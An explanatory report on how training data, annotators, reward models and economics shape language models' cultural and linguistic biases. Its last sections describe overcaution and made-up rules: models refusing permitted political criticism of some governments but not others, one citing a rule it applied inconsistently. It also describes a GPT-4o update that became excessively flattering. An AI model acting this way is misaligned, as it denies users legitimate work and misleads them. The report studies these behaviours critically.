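A government can repeat its own view or delete other people's, and the two can give a corpus a similar slant. Suppose 1,000 web pages discuss a policy, with 600 in favour and 400 against. If newspapers then publish 1,000 favourable pages from a government script, the favourable share rises from 60% to 80%. If censors instead delete 300 of the critical pages, it rises to 86%. (The numbers are invented.)

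Repeated text and missing text need different remedies. Deduplication can reduce repetition, though the developers of CulturaX had already removed duplicates and 3.1 million matches with state-coordinated media remained. Deduplication cannot restore the 300 critical pages. The developer would have to find the missing arguments elsewhere, perhaps in text by exiles or in another language, and the model would then have to transfer them to the context where they were missing.

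Waight and colleagues measured repetition in CulturaX but could not count pages that censors had deleted or that writers had never dared to publish. Their comparisons of languages and countries capture the combined effect of scripted text and missing pages, so some of the slant they attribute to state control may come from the missing pages rather than the scripted text.

### State media in 114 languages

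In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for state media from around the world. Their collection, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million if pages collected in more than one crawl are counted only once.

State media here includes both outlets that a government controls and public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Li and colleagues sorted outlets into these two groups using ratings from State Media Monitor (2025), a project that assesses outlets' funding, ownership and editorial control.

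Among English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole, controlled and independent, fell from 0.36% of all English pages in FineWeb to 0.19%. These figures imply that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

The share of controlled pages rose in two steps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. Around 2024 the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to publishers opting out of crawling, which is plausible because accurate and politically neutral news outlets are the most likely to block OpenAI's crawler. If a corpus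 has 60 controlled pages and 40 independent ones, and blocking removes 35 of the independent ones, the controlled share rises from 60% to 92% with no new articles.

A change in one rating also affects the figures. The US Agency for Global Media runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Asia and other broadcasters. State Media Monitor changed the agency's rating from independent to controlled in 2025, after the Trump administration took direct charge of it. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so a Voice of America report from 2014 counts as controlled. Applying the ratings this way affects about nine million English pages.

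Each outlet keeps one rating throughout, so the new label can't create a trend by itself, but it changes the size of this one. Under the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. The label may also be too broad. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) bases the current rating on reported interference at Voice of America, and cautions that broadcasters the agency only funds need separate assessments.

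In smaller languages, state media can supply a much larger part of the corpus.

| Language | Share of FineWeb-2 pages from state media | Part of that from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

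A high share of state media pages can benefit a language. Independent broadcasters supply all such pages in Māori and Nynorsk, and without them both languages would have less reliable news text. In Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, the outlets behind the remaining 41.5% of the state media pages have no rating. The controlled pages may also include some from Radio Free Asia, which has a Uyghur service and shares its parent agency's rating. The 17.8% therefore isn't a reliable measure of the Chinese government's share of Uyghur text.

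The Chinese figure of 0.2% and Waight and colleagues' much higher 1.64% measure different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues searched for official wording on any site. Only 12% of the latter's matches were on known government or news sites, and those matches also make up about 0.2% of all documents. If other websites copy state media in Belarusian or Khmer too, the table understates state media's reach in those languages.

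The volume of text can also favour one side of a dispute. FineWeb has 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media and about 160,000 from Ukrainian state media. Some Russian articles say Crimea "rejoined" Russia in 2014, while Ukrainian ones describe an annexation. A model trained on FineWeb also learns from private newspapers, so its answers don't directly reflect this ratio of about 50 to one.

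Models that search the web while answering can take in the same articles without being trained on them. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, argues that such models often direct readers to state media because it is free, while major Western news sites charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers. Li and colleagues gave state media articles to four older models and asked them about disputed territories. With the articles, the models agreed with Wikipedia less often than they did unaided in eight of 16 set-ups, and more often in two.

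### Languages whose web text is mostly scripture

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when the institution produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently and writes in a language with little other material. The institution doesn't have to be a government. The researchers found signs of a similar effect in a small study of public health advice on vaccine schedules. Bible translations in small languages meet all the conditions too.

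*FineWeb2* (2025) introduced a multilingual corpus with 1,868 combinations of language and script, so Serbian, which uses two alphabets, counts twice. The paper reports that in 1,320 of them, about 70%, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Bible sites account for most of this, and Wikipedia's share is small in most languages.

The developers classified whole websites rather than individual pages. Their list of Bible sites includes those of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which publish more than scripture. They also labelled only the most common sites, so the count excludes religious text on smaller ones. The 70% is a share of languages, mostly ones with few documents, so scripture makes up far less of the whole corpus.

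Translation research depends on the same sources. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, uses the Bible because it exists in more than 2,000 languages and many of the translations have permissive licences. The paper also uses web pages and PDF documents in more than 2,000 languages, but without translations. Two of its translated collections cover far fewer languages than the Bible. One has sentences and short documents translated by people into more than 100 languages, and the other has 4,000 words and short phrases in 173. Both add everyday vocabulary but, because they were translated from English, little about local life.

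For several languages, the Bible is the only text with a matching translation in another language, according to *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022). The Bible's numbered verses make it easy to line up translations in thousands of languages. The same paper describes JW300, a corpus in 343 languages that is mostly religious but also includes reports on the persecution of Jehovah's Witnesses. For 13 Indian languages, it lists a collection of news updates from the prime minister's website, which are secular but give the government's account of its own work.

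Scripture covers a narrow range of topics, which is a different problem from repetition or censorship. Even if every page is accurate, well written and different from the rest, the language can still lack text about most of modern life. For example, the Gospels contain a word for fever, but the patient recovers when Jesus touches her hand. A model could learn the word from that passage without learning when a child with a fever should see a doctor. It could also learn an old-fashioned or solemn style and use it in a text message.

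A large model may fill some of these gaps with knowledge from English, but it is uncertain how well this works in languages whose available text is mostly scripture. FineWeb-2 used test models trained in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, all of which have plenty of text besides scripture. Removing the religious material would be a poor remedy because it would leave many languages with almost no text.

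### Models trained on one hospital's records

Medical records used as training data often come from a single source because privacy rules make them hard to share. They are also narrow, since each hospital has its own forms, abbreviations and mix of patients.

*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a model trained on millions of notes from NYU Langone, a group of hospitals in New York. It predicts outcomes such as whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The researchers found that further training on a particular hospital's records could improve the model's predictions there. But the hospitals they compared belonged to the same group, so the result is weak evidence of how well NYUTron would work in another city or country.

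Many other researchers have used MIMIC, a database of anonymised records from one hospital in Boston. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues trained a model on about two million of its notes. This improved the results on three of five medical language tests, but not on the other two, in which the model had to find names, dates and other identifying details in patients' notes. To protect patients, the people who prepared MIMIC had replaced those details with placeholders.

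## Whose judgements shape a model after pretraining?

Many people wrote the text that GPT-3 learned from, but about 40 contractors supplied the example answers and ratings that turned it into InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Post-training gives a small group a lot of influence over how a model answers. The group includes annotators, the researchers who instruct them and, increasingly, other language models. Their combined choices can remove an answer that a fifth of people prefer, even if nobody intends to.

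### From example answers to a reward score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Developers have changed many details since, but the basic steps are still common.

Annotators first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and the model learned to imitate these answers. More than 96% of the material was in English. The model can pick up assumptions that the annotators share without anyone noticing. For example, if they all take a question about tax deadlines to be about America, the model learns to do the same.

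The model then produced between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, and an annotator ranked them. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The annotator can only choose among answers the model has written, so if all nine give the American deadline, the annotator cannot reward the Kenyan one.

The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model modified to give each answer a single score. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between two answers' scores reflects the odds that an annotator would prefer one to the other. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about who ranked the answers.

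Finally, InstructGPT answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model, not people, scored the answers. Training then made high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty kept InstructGPT close to the version trained on the examples.

Developers can also have a language model do the rating, sometimes by applying written principles. The developers choose the model and decide what the principles say.

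### How an 80% preference can become the only answer

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad when their parents want them to stay. One answer gives direct advice: take the job if you want it. The other advises the user to defer to their parents. Of 100 annotators, 80 prefer the direct answer and 20 prefer the family one. (These numbers are invented.)

The odds are four to one, so the reward model should score the direct answer higher by ln 4, or 1.39. If the family answer scores 0, a model that gives the direct answer 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11. A model that always gives the direct answer averages 1.39, so a model trained only to raise its average score should stop giving the family answer altogether.

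The penalty for moving too far can preserve some of the minority answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula that this kind of training approximates. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e* to the power of (β × its score). A larger β means a weaker penalty. In this example, training multiplies the odds of the direct answer by 4 to the power of β.

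| Direct answers before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

A model that starts evenly divided reproduces the annotators' split only when β is 1. A model that already favours direct advice because of its pretraining text ends up more lopsided than either the text or the annotators, because the two skews multiply.

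Majority voting can shrink the minority's share of the preference data before the reward model is trained. If five annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the direct answer wins 94% of the time instead of 80%.

A split of this size would not be unusual. Two annotators drawn at random from the 100 would agree 68% of the time, and InstructGPT's annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons. But some of their disagreements were probably careless mistakes rather than differences in values.

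Finished models have shown the same kind of narrowing. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. On most questions, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, gave one option a probability of more than 99%. People rarely agree that closely, even within one political party.

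The study is better known for finding that OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, while untuned models were closer to people on lower incomes, but the difference between income groups was small. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.71 for people earning at least $100,000 and 0.69 for those earning under $30,000. The untuned davinci scored 0.78 and 0.80. The tuned model was therefore a worse match for both groups, and that drop was much larger than the gap between the groups.

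A developer could instead train a model to reproduce the whole range of opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes this approach but notes that few other papers have tried it.

### Who the annotators are and what they are told

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35. OpenAI's annotators for an earlier project were more likely to be white and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which surveyed 21 of them.

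Less is publicly known about later OpenAI models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) relies on the InstructGPT paper to describe annotators because OpenAI had disclosed few details. It adds that ChatGPT users in 193 countries could give feedback by January 2024. This pool is much wider, but users who choose to give feedback may not be typical of the rest.

Annotators work to someone else's specification, so where they live is not enough to predict what a model will learn from them. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines, answered questions in a shared chat room and favoured applicants who agreed with them on test rankings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the annotators'.

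Instructions to annotators can counter a model's American defaults. The guidelines for judging finished models said that "football" shouldn't be taken to mean American football and that "the president" isn't necessarily the US president. But such instructions can also give a model new habits. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it listed several possibilities instead of saying the pumpkin would probably explode. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

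OpenAI also tested how much the choice of annotators mattered. The researchers divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose rankings they had learned from, and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Individual annotators therefore made little difference, but they all worked from the same guidelines and were hired through the same process, so the test can't show what a very different group, such as Nigerian grandparents, would have preferred.

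### PRISM: 1,500 people without a rulebook

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from a much more varied group and gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial subjects. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

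No model was the favourite of most people. In a sample matched to the US population, the most popular model would be the favourite about 45% of the time when shown alongside three others chosen at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Rankings also varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people were unstable.

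The researchers then simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, people who weren't men tended to be less satisfied than when a representative sample chose. A panel of 100 white Americans produced good average results for the whole population but worse ones for people who weren't white. An average can therefore hide a loss to a minority even when the raters are ordinary users.

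Participants' backgrounds explained only part of their disagreement. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed in which replies they liked. Participants also disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. On average, they rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100, compared with 86 to 89 for qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness.

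PRISM's participants were a broader group than InstructGPT's annotators but still far from representative of humanity. All of them spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### Community Alignment: when every answer is similar

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can only choose among the answers it is offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, gives the example of a user who says, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model writes four secular replies, the ratings can't record the preference for a religious one.

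To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four replies to each. Three were written to reflect different values. For example, one might emphasise religion and family tradition, another reason and individual choice, and the third a balance of the two. The fourth was the ordinary reply from Llama 3.3 70B.

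People varied widely within each country, but the five countries looked much alike. The 21 models tested varied far less than the people did. Nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values over tradition and self-expression over material security. Only 41% of participants had preferences that leaned at least as far as the models' answers towards both secular values and self-expression. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

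The 41% figure leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary reply, so it doesn't mean that most people dislike what models write. Americans chose that reply 61% of the time, and Indians only 35%. The default may therefore suit some countries better than others, although people could also have preferred it for its style.

Zhang and colleagues found that the replies being rated affect what a model learns, even when the rater stays the same. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the reply that best matched a given value, such as tradition. The replies came from one model, from 21 models, or from one model told to write four replies that reflected diverse values. Fine-tuning on the first two sets barely changed a model's leanings. Its answers matched the chosen value better than the original model's only about half the time, no better than chance. After fine-tuning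 on the deliberately varied replies, its answers were the better match about 70% to 90% of the time.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices among varied replies. The table compares it with PRISM and with an earlier dataset from Anthropic, in which 28 people gave most of the ratings.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Share not in English |
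|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

Community Alignment's annotators came from the same five countries as the survey. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement over a single prompt. But none of the annotators came from Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

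### Different raters or different rules?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both the raters and the rating procedure. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender, then trained models on different subsets of the ratings.

Models trained on ratings from liberals, white people and women scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservatives, Black people and men, respectively. But members of each group often disagreed with one another, so a rater's group doesn't reliably predict their judgement.

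How the ratings were collected and combined also mattered. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a choice between agree and disagree. Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the raters' backgrounds. These figures aren't enough to establish that, because a 53% larger reduction could still be only a few percentage points. Keeping every rating also leaves more training examples than keeping one verdict per reply, which may explain some of the improvement.

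### Written principles and machine raters

Some developers write a list of principles for how a model should behave and have a language model judge answers against it. Anthropic calls its list a constitution. If the list is public, the developer's assumptions are easier to inspect than those of 40 annotators. But a fixed principle can remove disagreement. If one principle is to support the user's independence, the judging model may choose the direct answer about the job abroad every time, where human annotators would have split 80 to 20. Ali and colleagues criticise fixed principles for this reason.

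There is little direct evidence about how much these lists contribute to cultural skew. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* compared three models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey answers from ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys predicted. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. The paper suggests that Claude's constitution contributes to the gap by encouraging personal autonomy.

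The audit's other results make that explanation doubtful. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same average gap as Claude. All three models were also slightly more deferential than the surveys predicted when a user asked about challenging a manager, which a general principle of autonomy wouldn't explain. The gap also appeared in a Western country, Germany, where it was 0.68. A proper test would train the same model with and without the principle.

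Machine raters can also be biased. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, studied four chat models, three of which were trained on GPT-4's ratings. The reward model for one of them, Starling, scored 99.4% of other countries less favourably than the United States. Surprisingly, this bias did not seem to carry over to the chat model trained with those scores. A skewed reward model is a warning sign, so developers still need to test the finished model.

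Some of a reward model's leanings come from its own pretraining. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, one built on Llama gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom", while one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same human ratings.

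The researchers found the same difference in the versions of Llama and Gemma that had only been through pretraining. The difference was moderate, and on average even the Llama-based reward models had more words about relationships than about achievement among their ten highest-scoring words. But the difference persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data, so replacing the annotators would not have removed it.

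Reward models may favour particular languages for similar reasons. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored answers most consistently when prompted in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent in English. The paper suggests that this pattern reflects the main language of pretraining. But Takase and Honda's estimates suggest that Qwen 3 was trained mainly on English text, though with far more Chinese than Llama or Gemma.

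### When post-training narrows a gap

Post-training can make a model more useful to everyone and still widen the gaps between groups. Ryan and colleagues asked models to guess the word from transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian English speakers. Before post-training, a model from the French company Mistral got about 8% right for all three groups. Training on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Post-training also increased the models' agreement with American opinions relative to opinions from China, Jordan and Nigeria.

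Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance in languages other than English, even unintentionally. Tülu, a chat model based on Llama 2, was meant to be fine-tuned on English examples, but about 13% of them were in other languages. Its answers to questions about short passages improved in most of the nine languages tested. On the same test, Zephyr, whose fine-tuning examples were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine.

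The mix of languages is a likely explanation, though the two models differed in other ways. It fits the results in Bengali, where both models got worse at answering questions. Tülu's examples included only 71 in Bengali, and Zephyr's included none.

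## Why do the gaps persist once developers know about them?

A developer can know that its model works badly in a language and still have little financial reason to improve it, because few speakers of that language are paying customers. But money can't explain every gap. Anthropic's best public model now does almost as well on exams in Yoruba as in English, yet in March 2026 several leading models refused to write protest flyers about some heads of state and wrote them about others.

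### Where the customers are

Suppose an improvement costs $1 million in either of two languages and persuades 1% of the people who use AI in that language to start paying $100 a year. In a language with 50 million users, it brings in $50 million a year. In a language with 500,000 users, it brings in $500,000, which is half what it cost. (The numbers are invented.)

People in rich countries use AI much more. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide figure at 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft bases these estimates on its own usage data, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so they may be rougher in countries where few people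 use its products.

Income seems to matter more than the size of a language. Norwegian has only a few million speakers, but Microsoft (2026) estimates that 48.6% of working-age people in Norway use AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States. Anthropic (2026) likewise found that GDP per person explained most of the variation in Claude use between countries. Use has also become more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use rising from 45% to 48%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026).

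### Low use as a result of poor service, and as a cause

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of language on AI use from that of income. In countries whose main language has little online text, 9.9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of that 11-point gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for income, electricity, internet access and age. They attribute the remaining 2.1 points to language, so by their estimate, use in these countries would be about a fifth higher without the language barrier.

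That estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 4% to 38%, and two of the study's four statistical methods gave ranges that just included zero. Sorting countries by language is also difficult. The researchers put Benin in the group with plentiful text and Côte d'Ivoire in the group with little, although French is the official language of both.

People's choice of language may also help explain why the gaps persist. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from 227 countries, held between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was disproportionately high compared with the estimated share of the population who knew it. Other languages were rare in the conversations unless models scored at least about 65% in them on a translated exam.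 Above that level, use generally rose with the score. Models averaged 41.3% across five African languages, and African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

One would expect this if people switch to English when a model handles their own language badly. But early chatbot users may also have been better educated than their neighbours, and so more likely to know English. Daepp and Slaughter say that their data can't establish the cause, and that models have improved since 2024.

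Switching to English can also hide demand for other languages. If a Kenyan who would rather write in Swahili uses English because the answers are better, the company's records show one more English conversation and no sign that the user preferred Swahili.

Low use is probably both a result of poor service and a cause of it, but there is less evidence that it is a cause. Fewer users bring in less revenue and fewer ratings, which should make a language a lower priority. But African languages were nearly absent from Copilot usage in 2024, and the scores of Anthropic's models in Swahili and Yoruba have risen sharply since then, so low use doesn't prevent a developer from improving a model's exam results. Poverty also explains more of the difference in use between countries than language does.

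### The price of a message in Punjabi

Businesses that build products on a language model usually pay for each token, so a language that needs more tokens costs more. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured this with 2,009 sentences professionally translated into the languages of India. On the tokeniser OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, Punjabi needed 2.62 times as many tokens as English.

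GPT-5, which uses this tokeniser, is no longer OpenAI's best model, but OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists it at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A million English messages of 100 tokens each cost $125 to process. If the same messages need 250 tokens each in another language, they cost $312.50. Replies of the same length add $1,000 in English and $2,500 in the other language, for totals of $1,125 and $2,812.50. At the measured Punjabi ratio, the total is $2,947.50.

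A chatbot subscriber pays a flat fee, so the company bears the cost of the extra tokens. A Punjabi speaker who asks the same questions as an English speaker is then a less profitable customer, unless the subscription caps each person's tokens.

Extra tokens can also make a model slower, because it writes its answer one token at a time. At 50 tokens per second, a reply that is 100 tokens long in English takes two seconds, and the same reply in Punjabi takes just over five. *The African Language Tax* (2026) lists delay as a penalty for African languages, along with cost and lost context. Waiting times also depend on the hardware and the number of other users.

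Developers limit how many tokens of text a model can take into account at once. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) estimates how much text fits in a given language by dividing this limit by the ratio of that language's tokens to English tokens for the same content. By this estimate, 128,000 tokens of Punjabi hold about as much content as 49,000 tokens of English, so a Punjabi contract or medical history reaches the same limit much sooner than its English equivalent.

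The disadvantage can grow in long sessions, even for a language as well resourced as French. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, found that French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English on seven tokenisers of widely used models. Serval then simulated a session on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in which every turn sent the whole history again. Google charges twice as much for input once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. The French session reached that point at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as an English one. (The simulation left out the discounts that companies give for repeated text.)

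These ratios largely result from how developers design tokenisers. Punjabi needed 7.92 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's previous tokeniser, but only 1.54 times as many on one from Sarvam, an Indian developer. DeepSeek's tokeniser uses 5% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. In a small experiment, Serval found that making a quarter of a tokeniser's training text French cut the extra tokens needed for French from about 82% to 17%.

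Developers still have reasons to leave a tokeniser alone. A vocabulary has limited room, so a token added for one language can displace a token for another. In Serval's experiment, raising the French share from 25% to 75% cut the number of French tokens by only 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. Changing a finished model's tokeniser also means retraining at least part of the model. And a new tokeniser doesn't help every language. Santali, an Indian language with its own script, needed 12.8 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's older tokeniser and 13.7 times as many on the newer one.

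### Which tests a developer runs and advertises

A product page shows what a company thinks will persuade buyers. The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 14 tests, including coding, business tasks, protein design and robotics, but none that compares languages. Anthropic publishes language scores on a guidance page for developers already using its models. OpenAI has its own test of Indian languages and culture, IndQA. So both companies treat language coverage as part of the product, though Anthropic doesn't make it a main selling point.

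Developers can take a test seriously without advertising it, as Fable 5.2's scores in Yoruba show. They are more likely to neglect everyday customs, because neither the product page nor a translated exam covers them.

Developers seldom publish what it costs to test a model in each language, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, each taking 200 tokens to ask and 500 to answer in English. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, one run costs $216. A run costs $540 in a language that needs 2.5 times as many tokens, and testing 100 such languages costs $54,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

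Developers can reuse the answer key when they translate an exam, but to test knowledge of local customs, they have to write new questions and find people who know the place well enough to judge the answers. TALES, the study of stories set in India, needed more than a hundred annotators. The cost of such testing gives developers a reason to prefer translated exams.

### What user ratings reward

User ratings can change a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training. The model became excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI said that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model was slightly "off",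 but good ratings from users persuaded the company to release it.

The same process could favour the languages with the most users. Suppose a company receives a million ratings of English answers and 1,000 of Punjabi ones, and counts them all equally. A change that improves 1% of the English ratings improves 10,000 of them, which outweighs making every Punjabi rating worse.

People in different countries may also use the rating buttons differently. Ciklopea's *Lost in Translation*, a blog post from a translation company, repeats a popular but unconfirmed story that GPT stopped responding in Croatian because Croatian users had given its answers so many thumbs-down. The GPT-4o update is good evidence that ratings can distort a model, but it involved no comparison of languages.

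### Criticism of governments

Companies may also want to avoid legal trouble or accusations of political bias. The most direct evidence for this is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. It is funded through a trust that Meta set up, and the study included one of Meta's models, but Meta had no role in the study.

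In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies by sending requests in English, from Australia, about ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, the Board chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and made every request five times.

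Two of the seven requests were for political criticism, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board also counted a flyer as a refusal if it was neutral or full of praise.

The models differed greatly. The table shows the results for eight of them, each based on about 200 requests per column.

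| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

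These percentages come from the Board's main text. A separate table about Taiwan conflicts with some of them, for example by listing refusals for Gemini 3 Flash, and several of its rows look mislabelled. The overall difference is more reliable than the figure for any one model.

Some refusals cited the laws of the country concerned. When the Board asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer criticising the king of Thailand, it refused and mentioned Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarchy a crime. DeepSeek V3.2 refused to criticise the Saudi government partly because the flyer might break Saudi law. In one refusal to criticise Xi Jinping, Llama 4 Maverick described such material as potentially "sensitive or illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China".

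In other refusals, the model cited rules that it didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer about Turkey's president, once explaining that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

The Board says it cannot determine the cause. It suggests that models may have absorbed a bias from their training text, that post-training may have made them cautious, or that companies may have made policy choices to limit their liability. It also warns that the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable. Suzor, writing as a Board member in *An Export We Don't Want*, says that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the results without any deliberate censorship. Meta declined Osmonbekov's request for comment for *'Multi-part case study on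 China's media'* (2026), and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond.

A company-wide policy is an unlikely explanation, because Google's two models behaved differently. If Google's lawyers had wanted its models to avoid offending the Thai monarchy, Gemini 3 Flash should have refused as well. Local law doesn't easily explain the results for Taiwan, which protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate among the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Models may have learned to treat anything connected with Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive.

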